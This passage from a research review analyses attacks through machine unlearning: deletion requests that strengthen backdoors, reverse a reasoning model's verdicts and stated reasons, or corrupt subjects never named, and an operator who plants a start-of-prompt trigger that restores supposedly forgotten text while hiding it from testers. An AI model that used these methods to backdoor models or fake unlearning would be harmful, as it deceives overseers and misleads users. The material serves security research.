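The trigger had almost no effect on a model trained only on clean data, so the attack depends on the planted images. Deleting the cancelling images raised ASR by 75 points, and unlearning their original versions still raised it by 24. Approximate unlearning can therefore strengthen an existing backdoor even when the request doesn't contain the cancelling images. Accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points in all four cases. With SISA, the attack raised ASR from 8.91% to 89.01% and accuracy barely changed, so the loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from the approximate method.

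### What carries over to language models

The basic mechanisms don't depend on images. Gradient ascent has the same kind of side effects on a language model's answers. Text can also contain examples that cancel each other. For instance, the same phrase can come before a wrong answer in some documents and the right answer in others.

Finding a trigger is harder in text than in images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient towards a better trigger, but tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to compare separate substitutions. A changed word is also easier to see than a slightly brighter pixel. However, an attacker who plants data can avoid this search by choosing an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

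Success is also harder to define for a language model. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible answers, and the attack works if the classifier gives the one the attacker chose. A language model can express the same claim in many ways, or begin with the attacker's answer and then correct itself. An ASR for text therefore depends on how the researchers judge the answers, and may not be comparable with an ASR for images.

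The unlearning procedures differ as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked a single update without a retain term, while unlearning a language model usually takes many updates and often includes a retain term. Some of the highest success rates on images came after full retraining or SISA, which providers of large language models are unlikely to use. The results for approximate methods are more relevant, but they also come from small classifiers.

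The image attacks differ most from the language-model setting in how much of the training data the attacker owns. In the attack without planted data, the attacker supplied between 5,000 and 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. Someone who asks a language-model provider to remove their personal data may have contributed only a few pages to a training set of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is a closer match. The TOFU benchmark requires a model to forget 1% to 10% of its fine-tuning data, which is similar to the share that the image attacks removed.

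Plant-then-delete attacks need less data. The white-square attack used 400 planted images, or 0.8% of CIFAR-10. The same share of a trillion-token training set would be 8 billion tokens, but the number of planted examples may matter more than their share. When the researchers split CIFAR-10 into nine shards, they needed 1,500 poison and 1,000 cancelling images for a similar effect, or about 170 and 110 per shard. Each shard had a ninth of the data, yet it needed more than half as many poison images as the full dataset and slightly more cancelling images. If language models behave similarly, a huge training set offers less protection than its size suggests, but this comparison covers only datasets of roughly 5,600 to 50,000 images.

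## Can a request reverse a language model's sentiment judgements and its stated reasons?

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, as well as an answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. The attack by Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore has to change both the trace and the answer. They tested it mainly on sentiment classification, in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

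In one of the paper's examples, the original model correctly judges a review negative and gives sensible reasons. After the malicious request, it judges the same review positive, and its reasoning trace cites positive wording such as "superior", which does appear in the review. The paper also includes a failed attempt, in which the answer flips but the trace still supports the correct one.

### Changing the answer and the reasons together

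Research on honest unlearning suggests why such failures occur. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No added reasoning traces to existing unlearning tasks and found that methods aimed only at the answers left much of the forgotten material in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues found that traces still leaked information after the final answers no longer did. An attacker who targeted only the answer could therefore expect the old reasoning to survive in many cases and contradict the new answer.

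Pushing on the reasoning is harder. A person can say whether a trace supports an answer, but a yes-or-no verdict has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues replace it with something that does, which is the probability that the model writes a particular misleading trace and the wrong answer. For an input $x$, a misleading trace $r$ and a wrong answer $a$, this part of the attacker's loss is, in simplified form,

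$$A(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

The first term falls as the misleading trace becomes more likely. The second falls as the wrong answer becomes more likely once the model has written that trace. The second is probably easier to lower, since a model that has just written that a review is full of praise is unlikely to call it negative.

Another problem is that most tokens in a long trace may have little effect on its sentiment. Suppose a trace has 300 tokens, of which ten decide whether it reads as praise or criticism. If every token counts equally, those ten make up a thirtieth of the weight, and the attacker could lower the loss considerably by making the model better at reproducing filler. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that gives more weight to the words that most influence the verdict.

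Each example can be either removed or kept, which again gives too many combinations to try one by one. As in the 2024 attack on image classifiers, Chen and colleagues replace each yes-or-no choice with a continuous value and score the examples by gradient matching.

This search probably doesn't find the best possible request. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) calls a requester "adaptive" if they can see how earlier deletions changed the model before choosing the next one. The paper proves that, in a simplified learning problem, the best adaptive requester can do more damage than the best requester who fixes the order of deletions in advance. Chen and colleagues' attacker plans the request using the gradients of the original model. An attacker who could see the weights after each update might submit the request in instalments and recalculate the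 scores each time.

### What the sentiment experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested an "exact" unlearning attack, which uses selected requests, and an "adversarial" unlearning attack, which uses altered requests. They used gradient ascent (GA) as the unlearning method in the sentiment experiments.

The experiments used open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The sentiment data came from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

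| Test | Models | Data for the request | Result the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and altered requests | Skywork-OR1-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | 1% to 5% of the SST-2 fine-tuning data | Wrong answer, supporting trace |
| Requests prepared without access to the target model | The same two models and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B | Examples from a Twitter dataset, at a 5% unlearning ratio | Wrong answer, supporting trace |
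| Spoiled reasoning | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B | 2% to 10% of STAR-1, a safety-training dataset | Right answer, degraded trace |

In the sentiment tests, the attacker targeted 20 chosen inputs. An attack on an input counted as successful only if the final answer was wrong and another language model rated the trace coherent.

Both selected and altered requests beat their random baselines in every trial, and larger requests worked better. In one comparison, altered requests covering 5% of the data had three times the baseline's attack success rate. Altered requests also consistently outperformed selected ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited choice of genuine examples, which adding tokens widens.

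The two versions had different baselines. For selected requests, the researchers removed the same number of examples at random. For altered requests, they kept the attacker's forget set but replaced the optimised tokens with random ones. The threefold gap comes from altered requests, so it measures the benefit of optimising the added tokens, not of choosing the examples. A provider could in principle detect altered requests by comparing them with its own fine-tuning data.

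A comparison with random requests is essential here because sentiment has only two labels. GA on film reviews can damage a model's ability to judge them whichever examples it removes, and a model reduced to guessing would be wrong about half the time. In a task with many possible answers, general damage would seldom produce the one the attacker wanted. Requiring a coherent trace rules out some accidental successes, but a damaged model could still write a plausible argument for a wrong guess, and a lenient judge would accept it.

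Twenty inputs is also a small sample. If an attack succeeded on 12 of 20 randomly drawn inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar inputs would be about 36% to 81%. The consistent ordering across request sizes is better evidence that the attack works than the ratio between any two success rates.

### Requests prepared on another model

In the black-box experiments, the attacker prepared the request on one model with examples from a Twitter dataset, and the provider applied it to a different model, which had been trained on SST-2. A request prepared on OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B scored 0.85 against Skywork-OR1-7B, and one prepared on Skywork-OR1-7B scored 0.94 against OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B.

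The scores of 0.85 and 0.94 are "max-normalised", meaning that the researchers divided each ASR by the highest one in the comparison. A score of 0.94 therefore corresponds to an ASR of about 85% if the highest was 90%, but about 38% if the highest was 40%. The scores show that an attack loses little of its relative strength when it moves between these models, but not how often it succeeds.

The result still matters for models whose weights are secret, because an attacker could prepare the request on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and use it against one several times larger. But all three models are small by current standards, and the source and target data are both short texts with sentiment labels. Transfer to a much larger commercial model, or to a different kind of task, would be a harder test.

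### Spoiling the reasoning while keeping the answer

In another variant, the attacker wants the model's reasoning to get worse while its final answers stay correct. Anyone who used the reasoning trace to understand or audit a decision would then have a poor account of it, and checking only the answers would not reveal the problem.

The researchers measured this with ROUGE-L recall, the share of a reference text that reappears in the model's output in the same order. If the score is $R_0$ before the attack and $R_1$ after it, then

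$$\text{degradation} = \frac{R_0 - R_1}{R_0}, \qquad \text{preservation} = \frac{R_1}{R_0}$$

They calculated degradation for the trace and preservation for the final answer. With one of the unlearning methods they tested, degradation of the trace rose from 0.4 to 0.7 as the request grew from 2% to 10% of the data. A trace that originally reproduced 60% of its reference would drop to 36% at the smaller request size and 18% at the larger one. Preservation of the answer stayed above 1.0, so the answers, if anything, moved slightly closer to their references.

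ROUGE-L compares wording, so these figures are weaker evidence about the quality of the reasoning. It would give a low score to a sound argument in different words and a high score to a trace that copied most of the reference but reversed one crucial step. The experiment does show that an unlearning request can change a trace substantially while barely changing the answer, so a provider can't infer from correct answers that the reasoning is intact.

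### From chosen inputs to a general slant

The sentiment results do not yet show that an unlearning request can make a model favour a product, a politician or a cause. The attacker's loss covers 20 particular inputs, and the attacker can lower it by making the model misjudge only those. A general slant would shift the share of positive verdicts across many reviews that the attacker had not chosen.

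The attack may be harmful enough for someone who cares about particular texts. It needs no trigger, so any user who submits one of the targeted texts can get the false judgement and the stated reasons for it. This also makes the change easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester who tries one of those texts doesn't need to know a secret phrase.

The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on sentiment classification, and the examples to be removed came from that fine-tuning data. Each example involved the same task as the targets, so its gradient was likely to affect the model's answers on them. A person asking for a blog post to be removed from a general-purpose chatbot's training data would usually have no examples that matched their targets so closely. The closest real case is a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' reviews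 or support tickets and lets customers withdraw them.

No published study appears to have used unlearning requests to steer a language model's opinions on open-ended questions. In the closest work, Li and colleagues used requests that made open-ended answers about demographic groups and other subjects wrong, but did not push them towards a view chosen by the attacker. The attack that Ren and colleagues tested makes a model less useful to ordinary users, also without controlling what it answers instead. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that unlearning refusals in one area can also reduce refusals in others, including bias, but the researchers were deliberately unlearning refusals.

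Studies of fairness provide another possible starting point. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work on how deletion requests that come disproportionately from a minority or majority group affect a model's fairness. They also describe a method by Surve and Pradhan for finding the training examples that contribute most to unfair results. An attacker could reverse that method to find the examples that do most to keep a model fair. Cianfarani and Cohen's framework lets the requester target any measurable property of a model, but their experiments covered only the accuracy of image classifiers.

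The mathematics of gradient matching gives some idea of how hard it would be to implant a general slant. Suppose the attacker wants favourable answers to $m$ different questions, and the gradients of the $m$ losses have equal length. If the gradients are at right angles to one another, a small step in the best shared direction lowers each loss by only $1/\sqrt{m}$ as much as a step of the same length aimed at that question alone, or a tenth as much with 100 questions. If the gradients all point the same way, the attacker can shift all 100 answers as easily as one.

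Sentiment verdicts may be close to the second case, since fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between the same two labels for every review. Questions about a politician's honesty, voting record and economic policy probably have less in common. Their answers also have no fixed labels, so the attacker would have to specify the desired view through many sample answers and hope the effect carried over to other wordings.

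Someone who wants to change what a chatbot tells people may also have easier options. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts fabricated evidence into the text a model reads before it answers. The attack exploits language models' tendency to trust outside material that looks credible, and it requires no change to the weights. However, the model has to encounter that evidence each time, whereas a successful unlearning attack would affect every user of the updated model until the provider noticed and repaired it.

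## Can a request corrupt answers about subjects it never names?

The sentiment attack relies on training examples that closely resemble its targets. Li and colleagues devised the Proxy Unlearning Attack, in which the attacker damages a model's knowledge of one subject by requesting the removal of others, called *proxies*. The target might be a brand or a medical term that the provider would not agree to remove.

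### Why subjects overlap inside a model

Li and colleagues use superposition to explain the attack. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network represents it as a direction in the space of activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but in an example from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a tiny network fits five features into two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon.

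Features whose directions form a regular pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31. If the activations move one unit along one feature's direction, the readings for its two neighbours rise by 0.31 and the readings for the other two fall by 0.81. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes it hard to edit one feature without changing the others.

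The effect on unlearning is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $k_i$ be the input when the model reads about subject $i$, and $u_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient ascent (GA) on subject $i$ changes the weights to $W + \eta\, u_i k_i^{\top}$. The layer's output for another subject $j$ then changes by

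$$\eta\,(k_i \cdot k_j)\,u_i$$

If the two inputs are at right angles, the output for subject $j$ stays the same. The more they overlap, the more that output changes.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a similar result for knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts in a model. With the editing methods they studied, changing a layer's output for subject $i$ by $\delta$ also changes its output for subject $j$ by $p\,\delta$, where

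$$p = \frac{k_i^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^{\top} C^{-1} k_i}$$

The covariance matrix $C$ describes how the inputs vary. Including its inverse is equivalent to *whitening* the inputs, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

Without whitening, almost any two subjects look alike, because a language model's activations all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If activations typically vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, whitening turns these vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

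Li and colleagues put each subject's name into the same question templates, average the activations on the name at each layer, whiten the averages, and calculate the cosine between each pair of subjects. They count two subjects as overlapping if their cosine reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker looks for removable subjects that overlap strongly with the target but not with almost everything else, since removing a subject that overlaps with almost everything would damage the whole model.

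Superposition probably does not fully explain overlaps this strong. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts that typical overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which suggests an overlap of around 0.016. Across 10,078 pairs of targets and proxies, the highest cosine in any layer averaged 0.991, so the two subjects have nearly the same representation at that layer. The overlap also depends on context. For 30 pairs with demographic targets, it was 0.9996 when the model read only the names and 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 between the targets and unrelated subjects.

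*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues add that a successful intervention on a model does not alone show that it has more features than dimensions. The attack can work even if that question remains open, as long as overlap in the activations predicts which subjects a request will damage.

### What happened to the targets

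Li and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The targets came from datasets of general facts, medical terms and demographic groups, and the attacker could choose proxies from up to 100,000 subjects in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. The researchers asked the model what each subject is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for factual correctness. Before unlearning, every subject had to score at least 0.5 on all three questions.

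Across all settings, target scores fell by an average of 0.331, while scores for unrelated subjects fell by 0.082. Random requests of the same size lowered target scores by only 0.052. The table averages the results for GA and negative preference optimization (NPO), which were broadly similar.

| Model | Targets | Fall in target score, chosen proxies | Fall in unrelated score, chosen proxies | Fall in target score, random request | Fall in unrelated score, random request |
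|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | General facts | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Medical terms | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Demographic groups | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | General facts | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | Medical terms | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | Demographic groups | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The largest fall in a single setting, from 0.850 to 0.281, was for demographic groups in Llama. Medical and demographic targets always fell more than the proxies named in the request, perhaps because several proxies acted on each target. The attack was least selective for general facts in Qwen, where the targets fell less than twice as far as unrelated subjects.

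A difference in fragility alone can't explain the damage, because the same targets lost little after a random request. This control is important because the targets and the unrelated subjects came from different datasets, and words such as "women" or "child" might be more fragile than the average Wikidata entry.

However, the control matches the size of the request but not how much the model forgot. Proxies that all overlap with one target probably overlap with one another, so their gradients reinforce each other. Sixteen gradients of equal length produce a step 16 times as long as one gradient alone if they all point the same way, but only 4 times as long if they are at right angles to one another. The chosen requests may therefore have changed the model more than the control requests did. A closer control would use proxies chosen for a different target, which should reinforce one another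 to a similar degree.

The scores also depend on a judge model from the same family as one of the models under attack. Any constant leniency would largely cancel out, because the judge scored answers both before and after unlearning. A second measure, which doesn't use the judge, is the average penalty per token that the unlearned model assigns to the answer it gave before unlearning. The penalty rises as that answer becomes less likely. In the setting with the largest fall in scores, it reached 55.4 for the targets and 7.9 for unrelated subjects. This supports the judge's ranking, but a penalty of 7.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,600 per token. The model's answers about unrelated subjects had evidently changed too, even though their average score fell by only 0.093.

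### What limits the attacker's choice

An attacker can't damage every subject, because some have no suitable proxy. With a pool of 10,000 removable subjects, Li and colleagues found proxies in Llama for 63 demographic and 273 medical targets. Expanding the pool to 100,000 raised these numbers to 86 and 1,069. They measured damage only for targets with enough proxies, so the average damage they report probably overstates the risk to a typical subject.

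Adding proxies helped more in Llama than in Qwen. For demographic targets in Llama, the fall grew from 0.117 with one proxy to 0.417 with sixteen. In Qwen, it stayed between 0.117 and 0.133 with eight or more. Li and colleagues suggest that further proxies help only if they cover overlapping directions that earlier ones missed.

The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's activations. In the black-box tests, the researchers used one Qwen model to choose proxies and submitted the request to Qwen-2.5-7B. The results are averages over the three datasets and both unlearning methods.

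| Where the attacker chose the proxies | Fall in target score | Fall in unrelated score |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The larger substitute worked almost as well as direct access. The smaller one caused half the damage, still about twice the effect of a random request. All three models come from the same family, so an attacker targeting a closed commercial model would need a public model from that model's family, or would have to rely on overlaps carrying over between families, which these tests did not cover.

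The experiments also assume that the provider accepts a subject's name and removes what the model knows about it. A service that unlearns only submitted documents would change what the attacker can control, because two documents may not overlap in the same way as two names.

Larger models may be less exposed. Hu and colleagues measured overlap in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and found that it generally weakened as models grew. But some of the strongest overlaps, which the attack exploits, persisted. In the first layer of four models, from GPT2-Small to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, $p$ was above 0.95 for the names Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. The names begin and end alike, so part of this match may reflect shared word fragments instead of shared facts.

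### How unrelated are the damaged subjects?

A provider who reviewed a request by eye might notice proxies that resembled an important subject. Li and colleagues compared the names in their pairs and found an average word overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, with averages of 0.263 for general facts, 0.025 for medical terms and 0.016 for demographic groups. They also used a separate language model to measure similarity of meaning, which averaged 0.657. They call this moderate, but without a figure for random pairs it is hard to tell how far apart the subjects are.

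Hu and colleagues examined their strongest overlaps and concluded that those pairs were closely related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes "incidental" interference from "structural" interference, which occurs because the features are related in the data. A reviewer could anticipate some structural overlap by considering which subjects belong together, but incidental overlap would be visible only in the model's activations.

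Research on ordinary unlearning has found that it can spread to both similar facts and related topics. In one test, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning the capital of France also unlearned the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing knowledge related to biological weapons, using questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from the removed material. Accuracy fell most on the nearest topics, and the loss generally shrank with distance. This pattern was nearly identical across four model families.

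These curves are averages over many topics, so they can show little damage to distant subjects even when answers about a few of them are badly corrupted. The attacker searches for those few subjects.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearning can damage answers to harmless questions even when the request is not malicious. They trained a second model to write harmless questions that an unlearned model would answer badly. After unlearning with representation misdirection (RMU), the model's answers to 98.7% of the final set of questions received the lowest possible score, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. The search had kept only questions that produced gibberish, so the result shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

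Overlap in the activations also only partly predicts where damage will appear. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to unlearn a fifth of the personal details that a 3-billion-parameter model had learned from the Enron company's emails. Before unlearning, direct questions recovered 14.53% of all the details. Afterwards, they recovered 0.49% of the removed details and 0.43% of the others, which nobody had asked to remove. Gradient similarity predicted which details the model forgot, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation for activation similarity was at most 0.36, and links in the company's email network were not predictive.

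The single-layer formula suggests why. For two subjects, the dot product of the gradients is

$$(k_i \cdot k_j)(u_i \cdot u_j)$$

so overlapping inputs matter only to the extent that the output gradients are also aligned. The Enron questions all used the same template, however, and the model may have partly stopped answering that kind of question at all.

### Is this bias?

Some of the errors read like ordinary answers. After the attack, a model described Australia as a 2008 science fiction action film and the military as a first-person shooter game. When asked what "women" refers to, it described a 2008 psychological thriller. Films called *Australia* and *The Women* came out that year, but neither matches the model's description, so the model may have used a rarer meaning of each word. Other answers were incoherent. When asked "What is Nintendo?", the model replied that Nintendo "is known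 as Nintendo" and then repeated the word "known".

Li and colleagues also asked both models how to respond to a spammer who wants Nintendo described as a medical-technology provider. The original model declined to misrepresent the company. The attacked model said Nintendo could be described that way and cited the Wii Balance Board, a video game accessory. Because the question supplied the false claim, this example shows that the attacked model was less resistant to a false suggestion. It doesn't show that an attacker can plant a falsehood of their choosing.

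This attack is therefore poorly suited to making a model produce negative statements about a religion or a company. The attacker can choose the target, within the limits set by the available proxies, but cannot choose the content of the errors.

Under some definitions, the damage is still a form of bias. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) says that a system erases a social group when it fails to recognise the group's members or attributes. A model that mistakes "women" for a film title arguably does this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts erasure as a representational harm, alongside stereotypes and cultural misrepresentation.

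*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats erasure as distinct from stereotyping and demeaning. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a definition based on speech act theory requires an erasing act to invoke "within-hierarchy similarity to disempower" a group, or roughly, to treat groups in a social hierarchy as alike in a way that takes power from one of them. Mistaking a group's name for a film title does not clearly meet that test.

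Unequal accuracy is another possible form of bias. A model might describe one religion correctly and another wrongly because an attacker targeted only the second. After the attack, the model called Islam "the primary religion of the Baha'i faith's predecessor" and answered a question about the risks of generalising about Islamic people with a remark about the film *The English Patient*. These answers would mislead or confuse a reader, but they aren't hostile. Li and colleagues scored answers for factual correctness and averaged the scores over all the demographic targets. To show prejudice, researchers would also have to compare the errors between groups and check whether they are demeaning.

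## Can unlearning plant a hidden trigger in a language model?

Unlearning can plant a hidden trigger if the attacker runs the process. In the main experiment on this question, Shang and colleagues acted as the unlearning operator, not as an outsider who submits a request. An operator could also plant a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, but unlearning gives them an innocent explanation for changing the model.

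### A change to the retain loss

The attack keeps the usual forget set $D_f$ and retain set $D_r$, and adds a third set of examples, $D_p$, to the retain loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r \cup D_p)$$

The operator makes $D_p$ by copying some forget-set examples and adding the trigger to each prompt. In the main experiments, there were a tenth as many copies as forget-set examples. With negative preference optimization (NPO), the retain loss penalised the model for departing from the original model's predictions. Training therefore pushed the model to forget a passage when the trigger was absent and to predict it as before when the trigger was present. These aims conflict because the two versions of a prompt differ by only a few tokens.

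The table shows the NPO results. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forgotten text matches the original, and the question scores measure how well it answers questions about that text. The WMDP rows give the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Model | Before unlearning | After honest unlearning | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
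|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Books, verbatim recall | ICLM-7B | 99.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| MUSE-Books, questions | ICLM-7B | 45.83 | 23.93 | 24.42 | 55.52 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall | Llama-2-7B | 56.25 | 25.27 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| MUSE-News, questions | Llama-2-7B | 63.70 | 56.58 | 51.76 | 58.94 |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | 67.14 | 22.80 | 29.07 | 38.65 |
| WMDP biology | Qwen-2.5-14B | 80.54 | 39.43 | 42.44 | 62.74 |

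The attack worked best on the Harry Potter books. The model unlearned without the attack still had a verbatim recall of 0.00 when given the trigger, so the phrase does not recover forgotten text by itself.

The triggered copies covered only a tenth of the forget set, yet the trigger brought back most of the tested text. The model seems to have learned a general response to the trigger instead of relearning particular passages. With the trigger, its question score is about ten points higher than the original model's. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain that, and the extra training may also have brought the wording of the answers closer to the references.

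Recovery was weaker elsewhere. On WMDP, the trigger restored about a quarter of the lost accuracy in Zephyr-7B and about half in Qwen-2.5-14B, although backdoors trained with representation misdirection (RMU) restored more in both models. On the news articles, the backdoored model without its trigger recited less of the forgotten text than the model unlearned without a backdoor, so a tester comparing the two would probably have preferred the backdoored one.

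### Why the trigger has to come first

Shang and colleagues trained separate models with the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt. These are the MUSE-Books results for a trigger phrase stating the current year.

| Position of the trigger | Verbatim recall, no trigger | Verbatim recall, with trigger | Question score, no trigger | Question score, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
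| Start | 0.02 | 90.71 | 24.42 | 55.52 |
| Middle | 0.28 | 1.47 | 29.73 | 29.95 |
| End | 0.92 | 0.45 | 37.85 | 17.48 |

The backdoor restored the text only when the trigger came at the start of the prompt. When the trigger was at the end, the attack failed, since the model kept more of its knowledge when the trigger was absent and answered worse when it was present. Two other triggers, a row of symbols and a cue to reason in steps, also restored verbatim recall only when placed at the start.

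Shang and colleagues explain this with *attention sinks*. A language model predicts the next token by combining information from the tokens before it. Each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Attention sinks are the first few tokens, which often receive a large share of the total weight even when they mean little. They arise partly because nearly every later position can use information from them.

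A trigger at the start occupies the positions that already attract the most attention. Averaged over 256 forget-set examples, backdoor training greatly increased attention to a trigger at the start, but changed attention far less when the trigger was in the middle. A trigger at the start also raised the probability of the backdoored model's most likely next token, while one in the middle lowered it.

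A simpler explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so a trigger can influence the activations computed for the question only if it comes before the question. This probably contributes, but it doesn't explain why small shifts near the start matter so much. Putting three irrelevant tokens in front of the trigger reduced verbatim recall from 90.71 to 1.41, even though the whole question still came after the trigger. The question score fell more gradually, to 42.05 with three extra tokens and 27.63 with seven.

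Changing the trigger's wording mattered much less. Recall stayed at about 89 when the researchers replaced or abbreviated a word in the trigger. A tester who guessed roughly the right phrase could therefore activate the backdoor, but only by putting the phrase at the start of the input. Many chatbots place developer instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. This would push a user's trigger away from the start and might disable a backdoor trained without such a prompt. A system prompt would not stop someone who runs a downloaded model and controls the entire input.

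To test the role of the sinks directly, Shang and colleagues set the attention to the first eight tokens to zero in every head and layer, without changing the weights. Verbatim recall with the trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14. The question score fell from 55.52 to 40.77 with the trigger and rose from 24.42 to 32.85 without it. The trigger therefore still raised the score by about 8 points, compared with 31 before. The score for answers about the retain set fell only slightly, from 60.47 to 58.02.

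The masking result is causal evidence that the recovery depends on attention to those positions. It is weaker evidence that they matter because they are sinks, since the trigger also sits there. The mask hides much or all of the trigger from the rest of the prompt, which would disable almost any backdoor. It might also disrupt long recitation in general, and applying the same mask to the original model would test this. The test with extra tokens avoids the first problem because it leaves the trigger readable, and it also suggests that the opening positions matter.

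Ordinary backdoors do not seem to depend on position in this way. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four backdoor tasks without any unlearning. In all three positions, triggers that reversed or steered the model's sentiment succeeded 100% of the time, and triggers that caused refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A trigger meant to bypass the model's safety training worked only 31% to 36% of the time and was no more effective at the start.

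They conclude that the forget loss causes the sensitivity to position, because it suppresses the memory except where the sinks preserve a path to it. However, the ordinary backdoors in the comparison also differed in model, trigger and training method. The task was also easier for the ordinary backdoors, since a refusal can be much the same every time, while the unlearning backdoor has to restore a different passage for each prompt.

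### What the value-norm term adds

A token's influence depends on both its attention weight and its *value vector*, which carries the information that the head passes on. The head multiplies the vector by the weight. A sink with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 therefore contributes a vector of length 0.06, while an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.1. Sinks can thus receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on the answer.

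In the basic version of the attack, training lengthened the value vectors at the sink positions, both with and without the trigger. With the trigger, this could help carry the signal, but without it the model was supposed to behave like an honestly unlearned one. Shang and colleagues added a loss term that penalises differences between the lengths of these vectors (their *value norms*) and those in a reference model. The reference is an honestly unlearned model for ordinary forget-set prompts and the original model for triggered prompts. The operator therefore has to do the honest unlearning first.

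With the year phrase as the trigger, the extra term raised verbatim recall from 70.60 to 90.71. Recall with the other two triggers barely changed, at about 57 and 80. The term concealed the attack more consistently, making the forgetting more convincing for all three triggers. Without the trigger, question scores fell from 27–32 to 20–25, close to the honest model's 23.93. The term also let the operator use fewer triggered copies. When these made up 5% of the forget set instead of 10%, the basic attack no longer restored the original question score, but the version with the extra term still exceeded it.

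### Unlearning as a tool for sharpening a backdoor

*Forget the Unneeded* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses unlearning for a different purpose. Its attacker wants to backdoor a model for a task such as classifying hospital records, but has only a handful of examples. With so little data, the model may link the attacker's chosen answer to ordinary words that happen to appear in the poisoned examples, and the backdoor then fails or activates when it shouldn't.

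The attack uses prompt tuning, which trains a small set of vectors that are added to the language model's input, without changing the model's weights. The attacker uploads the tuned vectors to a public repository and waits for others to use them. No one asks for data to be removed, so this is another attack by someone who controls the training.

Each clean example has a poisoned copy with the trigger inserted and the label changed. The basic loss trains the model to give the correct label for the first and the attacker's label for the second. Yang and colleagues then add an unlearning loss on the poisoned copies:

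$$L_U = \exp\{-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})\}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. The loss is 1 when the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. At a divergence of 3, both the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the divergence have fallen to about 5% of their starting values. This shrinking gradient prevents the runaway growth of plain gradient ascent (GA), much as NPO's shrinking weight does.

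A second term keeps the model's predictions on the clean examples close to the old ones. Since each pair of inputs differs only by the trigger, the two terms together train the model to change its answer only when the trigger is present. A further *contrastive* loss keeps the model's internal activations close to their old values on clean text and pushes them away from those values on triggered text.

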